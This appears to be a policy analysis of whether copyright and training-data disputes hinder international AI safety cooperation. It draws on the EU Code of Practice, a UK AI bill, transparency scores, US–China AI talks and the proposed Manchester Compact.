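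Copyright law also gives developers a reason to keep their training data secret. In February 2023, Meta published a paper listing the training data for its first Llama model, including Books3, a collection of pirated books. Authors cited that paper when they sued Meta in July. Less than two weeks later, Meta's paper on Llama 2 described its training data only as a new mix of publicly available data. The lawsuit probably came too late to explain the change by itself, but Meta's lawyers could easily have anticipated being sued.

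Secrecy about training data also hinders safety testers. Suppose a tester gives a model 500 difficult questions about viruses and it answers 400 correctly. If the questions and answers were in the training data, the model may only have memorised them, and the tester has learned little about whether it could help someone make a weapon. Kochetkov uses the term "strategic opacity" for secrecy that developers maintain to avoid accountability. Models are also opaque because even their developers don't fully understand them, and no change in copyright law would fix that.

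But the developer could show the tester its records in confidence instead of publishing them. A novelist who wants to know whether the developer copied her book needs public information or a court order. The developer may still hesitate to share the records with the tester, because the novelist's lawyers could ask a court for them. A law that kept such records out of copyright cases would help the tester but make it harder for the novelist to find out whether her book was copied.

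### Where copyright rules could help

Some tools that governments develop for copyright and labelling are also useful for safety. If several countries accept the same hidden mark in AI-generated files, investigators can use it to trace a forged video.

Disclosure forms for training data could also be used for safety. According to *Who Owns the Knowledge?*, California has required developers of publicly available generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data since January 2026. The EU requires a summary too. A developer could keep one set of records for both, and a safety regulator could later add a few questions about, say, hazardous biology. That is much easier than persuading companies to accept a new form.

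The current summaries are too general to help authors or safety testers much. The EU's template lets developers describe private datasets broadly to protect trade secrets. Kochetkov examined 40 laws, rulings and policy documents from 2019 to 2026 and found no general duty for developers to acknowledge the authors whose works they trained on. California's law may not last, because President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that treats state AI laws as an obstacle to American competitiveness.

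Linking issues can also make a bargain possible. Suppose the EU cares most about protecting its authors, while the United States wants to spare its developers from repeating safety tests. The EU could accept American test results in return for American developers respecting European authors' opt-outs from AI training. Each government might refuse to make its concession without the other's.

### The EU's Code of Practice

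The EU's voluntary Code of Practice comes close to testing whether copyright gets in the way of safety. The EU published it in July 2025 to help providers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chapters on transparency and copyright cover every provider's duties under Article 53. A third chapter, on safety and security, is for the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

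Companies that sign the copyright chapter promise, among other things, to obey robots.txt files, keep their crawlers away from pirate sites and give copyright owners a way to complain. Those that sign the safety chapter promise to write a plan for managing risk, test their models for dangers such as helping someone make biological weapons, and report serious incidents.

| Developer | Transparency and copyright chapters | Safety and security chapter |
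|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI | Signed | Signed |
| xAI | Not signed | Signed |
| Meta | Not signed | Not signed |
| Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek | Not signed | Not signed |

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accepted that part of the Code promotes safety but said that "its copyright provisions are clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). It still has to meet the Act's copyright and transparency duties in some other way.

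Both sides of the argument can cite xAI's decision to sign the Code's safety chapter but not its copyright chapter. If the Code had been a single document, the company's objection to the copyright rules might have kept it from signing the safety commitments too. Because the chapters were separate, the objection had no visible effect on its safety commitment.

Google also disliked the copyright rules. When it agreed to sign, it warned that departures from EU copyright law could hold back AI development in Europe, but it accepted all three chapters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also accepted all three while fighting copyright lawsuits at home, so companies can apparently make such promises during litigation.

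Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. If copyright had been Meta's only objection, it could have signed the safety chapter alone, as xAI did about two weeks later.

The Chinese developers could also have signed the safety chapter alone. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed. They still can, since the European Commission's *General FAQ* sets no deadline and lets companies without a systemic-risk model sign the safety chapter voluntarily. Perhaps they do too little business in Europe to bother, or don't want officials in Brussels examining their models. Copyright can't easily explain their decision, because the safety chapter doesn't deal with it.

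The Code had 26 signatories at the start of August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The European Commission's latest list has 21, plus xAI. Accexible, a small company on an earlier version, is no longer listed, but all the large companies that Euronews named still are.

The US administration nevertheless accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Companies had an incentive to sign because signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. But that incentive also applied to the safety chapter, so the American complaint is poor evidence of a dispute specifically about copyright.

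### One British bill for both subjects

The British Labour government that took office in 2024 had planned a short bill to make developers of the most powerful AI models submit them for testing. In June 2025 the *Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed it by at least a year to prepare a broader bill that would also cover copyright.

Lord Holmes, a member of the House of Lords, had reintroduced a bill that March that also combined the two subjects. According to *Who Owns the Knowledge?*, it would create an AI authority, require independent audits, and make developers report the third-party data and works they used for training. Combining the subjects might win votes from people who care about authors, but it gives AI companies a second reason to oppose the bill.

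The postponement is some of the most direct evidence that a copyright dispute has held up a safety measure, though a domestic one. Copyright was probably only part of the cause. The *Guardian* had reported in February 2025 that ministers were holding back the short bill to stay in step with the Trump administration, so it might have stalled anyway. By December 2026 the government was instead waiting for an international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although Parliament was pressing for stronger oversight at home.

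### Training data and transparency scores

Secrecy is easier to measure than distrust. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about subjects such as data, computing power, safety tests and users. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025.

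Changes in method explain some of this movement. In 2024 the researchers began asking developers to submit information, which helped raise the scores. In 2025 they changed many of the questions and added xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Training data has still been among the subjects companies disclose least about in every edition.

Companies' secrecy about training data probably has more to do with competition than with copyright lawsuits. The 2025 edition found companies very secretive about computing power too, and that information would interest a competitor but be of little use in a copyright lawsuit.

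The timing also suggests that competition mattered early. OpenAI's GPT-4 report, in March 2023, said almost nothing about the training data and gave competition and safety as the reasons. Authors didn't start suing the company until June. OpenAI may still have had unstated legal worries, since programmers were already suing it over a coding tool.

IBM scored 95 for transparency in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14 under the same American copyright law. Lawsuits could still explain part of the gap, because a company that chose its training data cautiously takes less risk by describing it. But DeepSeek and Alibaba also scored below average, although Chinese courts have so far awarded only small sums in AI copyright cases. Litigation probably makes developers more secretive, but most of their secrecy would probably exist without it.

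Lawsuits also reveal information. The public knows about Anthropic's seven million pirated books because authors sued the company, and a judge can order a developer to hand over far more than an EU summary contains. This is of limited use to safety testers, who need the information before a model's release and may never see evidence that the parties keep confidential.

### Who joins what

If copyright disputes prevented governments from agreeing on AI safety, countries with similar rules on training data should tend to join the same AI agreements. Japan is a useful addition to the comparison because its rules are much more permissive than the EU's.

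| | US | UK | EU | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration on AI safety (2023) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Council of Europe AI convention (opened for signature in 2024) | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | No |
| International network of AI safety institutes (2024) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris summit statement (2025) | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New Delhi summit declaration (2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
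| Nominee on the *International AI Safety Report* panel (2026) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The EU and Japan have identical records despite their different rules on training data. The United States and the UK also have very different written rules, but their records differ only in the last row.

In late 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They published the o1 results in December, the same month that the UK began consulting on changes to its copyright law. If copyright disputes spread into safety work, trouble should have appeared first between these two countries.

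The American record changed after 2024, under a new president but with much the same copyright law. At the Paris summit, both the US and the UK refused to sign the statement. Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, and the UK complained that the statement lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not cover national security adequately. The statement included protecting intellectual property in a long list of aims, but neither government gave this as its reason for refusing. The UK has strict rules on training, so it had no obvious reason to object to the phrase.

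The United States also nominated an expert for the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, but Bengio and colleagues do not list it among the nominating countries for 2026. By then the report no longer covered copyright, so that subject is very unlikely to explain the country's absence.

China's absences have simpler explanations. The Council of Europe is an organisation of European states that promotes human rights and democracy, and China took no part in negotiating its AI convention. The network of safety institutes began mostly among American allies.

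In July 2025 China proposed its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. *Who Owns the Knowledge?* reports that the action plan China published at the same time mentions the lawful use of training data but doesn't deal with copyright in detail. A government could support the plan whether its own copyright rules are strict or loose. The plan's promise of technological help for developing countries seems a more likely reason to join the organization than copyright.

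The table has only six rows, and most of the commitments in it require very little of a government. A copyright dispute could also weaken the text of an agreement without changing who signs it.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Later that year Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel ended with the change of American president, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

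Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start again, and the talks that followed overlapped with the worst of the distillation dispute.

| Date in 2026 | Dispute | Talks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | US security agencies accuse Chinese developers of distillation | |
| 9 September | China rejects the accusation | China calls for more cooperation on AI |
| 16 September | | The US is reported to be open to discussing shared risks |
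| 19–20 September | | Officials discuss AI during trade consultations |
| 25–26 September | | Both sides announce a regular dialogue and an incident channel |
| October | The US bans Chinese AI products from civilian agencies | |
| 16 November | The US tightens its restrictions on AI chips | |
| 19 November | | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |

In China's first reply, a foreign ministry spokesperson told Washington to stop making unfounded accusations and said that both countries should strengthen cooperation (Chan 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). A week later, Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the United States was willing to talk about shared risks. The two governments announced their agreement 17 days after the accusation.

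The agreement is modest. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, says it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, briefly describes the same two outcomes without using "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, had expected only some basic terms from the first meeting, such as a definition of a frontier model.

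Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement he described goes further than the Lima understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons, but neither side has to let the other check its compliance.

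Accusations of distillation didn't prevent agreement on a dialogue, a hotline and a principle about weapons, but they could have weakened the agreement. It is hard to know whether they did, because Trump had his own reason for wanting a weak one. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* reports that in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, noted that it was odd for officials to discuss guardrails that their president publicly rejected.

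### The Manchester Compact

The UK takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that he would use it to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
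2. Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, including in science and medicine, and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

The announcement mentions neither copyright nor training data. British officials may consider the subject irrelevant to keeping humans in control, or they may have left it out because it would divide the G20 and they have no settled policy to offer. The UK Government had abandoned its preferred copyright reform eight months earlier.

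Training data could become an issue again under the second and third guardrails. An independent expert who checks for biological risks may well ask what data a model was trained on, and a developer facing copyright claims may not want to answer in writing. The UK's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December. If those standards require records of training data, negotiators will have to decide who may see them.

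The UK's bid for a global AI deal faces bigger obstacles than these disputes. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, describes Burnham's pitch of Britain as an honest broker, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) warns that the plan needs both the United States and China. Neither government has to change its copyright law to accept any of the four guardrails. The third guardrail, on independent checks, would be more awkward for a government that treats its best models as a military advantage.

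### Chips and military rivalry

American and Chinese officials openly describe AI as a contest. Bessent told CNBC that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their lead, AsiaOne reports. A government that believes this has a strong reason to reject any rule that would slow its own developers, even if there were no copyright laws.

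Export controls give China a grievance of its own. The American restrictions of 16 November also covered chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent, so they affect what those companies can train anywhere. Before the talks began, Brookings listed several issues the two governments needed to address, including export controls, open-source models and China's access to American models. Distillation falls under the last of these, but copyright isn't on the list.

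Military rivalry can obstruct agreement, but it can also give both sides a reason to want one, because a war started by a software error would be a disaster for each of them. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that when China and the US agreed on the AI incident channel, they also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. Governments seem most willing to cooperate where an accident would hurt both sides and neither has to reveal much about its models.

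The dispute over distillation is more likely to affect such talks than the one over copyright. It is directly between the two governments, and China has discussed it in the same statements as the AI dialogue. Most copyright disputes are between authors and companies, often in the same country, so Chinese diplomats have nothing to negotiate in a case such as an American novelist's lawsuit against OpenAI.

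### What would show a causal link

China's suspension of climate talks in 2022 is a good example of convincing evidence that a dispute obstructed cooperation. China announced the suspension, gave the Taiwan visit as its reason, and resumed the talks when relations improved. The evidence for the distillation dispute would be as convincing if the United States imposed sanctions on a developer such as Moonshot, China then suspended the AI dialogue and named the sanctions as its reason, and the dialogue resumed after Washington lifted them.

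Events so far suggest that these disputes don't prevent talks. The United States tightened its chip restrictions three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China went ahead with the meeting even though its whole AI industry needs those chips, so it seems unlikely to abandon talks over sanctions on one company. It may still have withheld some concession because of the chip restrictions, without either side making this public.

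To test whether lawsuits make developers more secretive, researchers could compare what a developer discloses about data and about computing power before and after someone sues it. Suppose a company's disclosure score for data fell from 6 out of 10 to 2 after a lawsuit, while its score for computing power stayed at 5. If both scores stayed the same at similar companies that had not been sued, the lawsuit would be the likely cause. If both scores fell at all the companies, competition would be a better explanation.

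The pending OpenAI case in New York offers another test. If Judge Stein rules that the training was fair use, OpenAI will have less to fear from describing its data, at least once any appeals are over. The lawsuits were probably an important reason for its silence if it then describes the data in detail, but probably not if it stays as secretive as it was in March 2023.

The drafts of the Manchester Compact would be better evidence than membership lists, because governments can sign a vague text whatever they think of each other's copyright laws. If governments removed a clause from an early draft that gave safety testers access to training records, after developers complained that copyright owners might obtain those records, a copyright dispute would have weakened a safety agreement without reducing the number of signatories.
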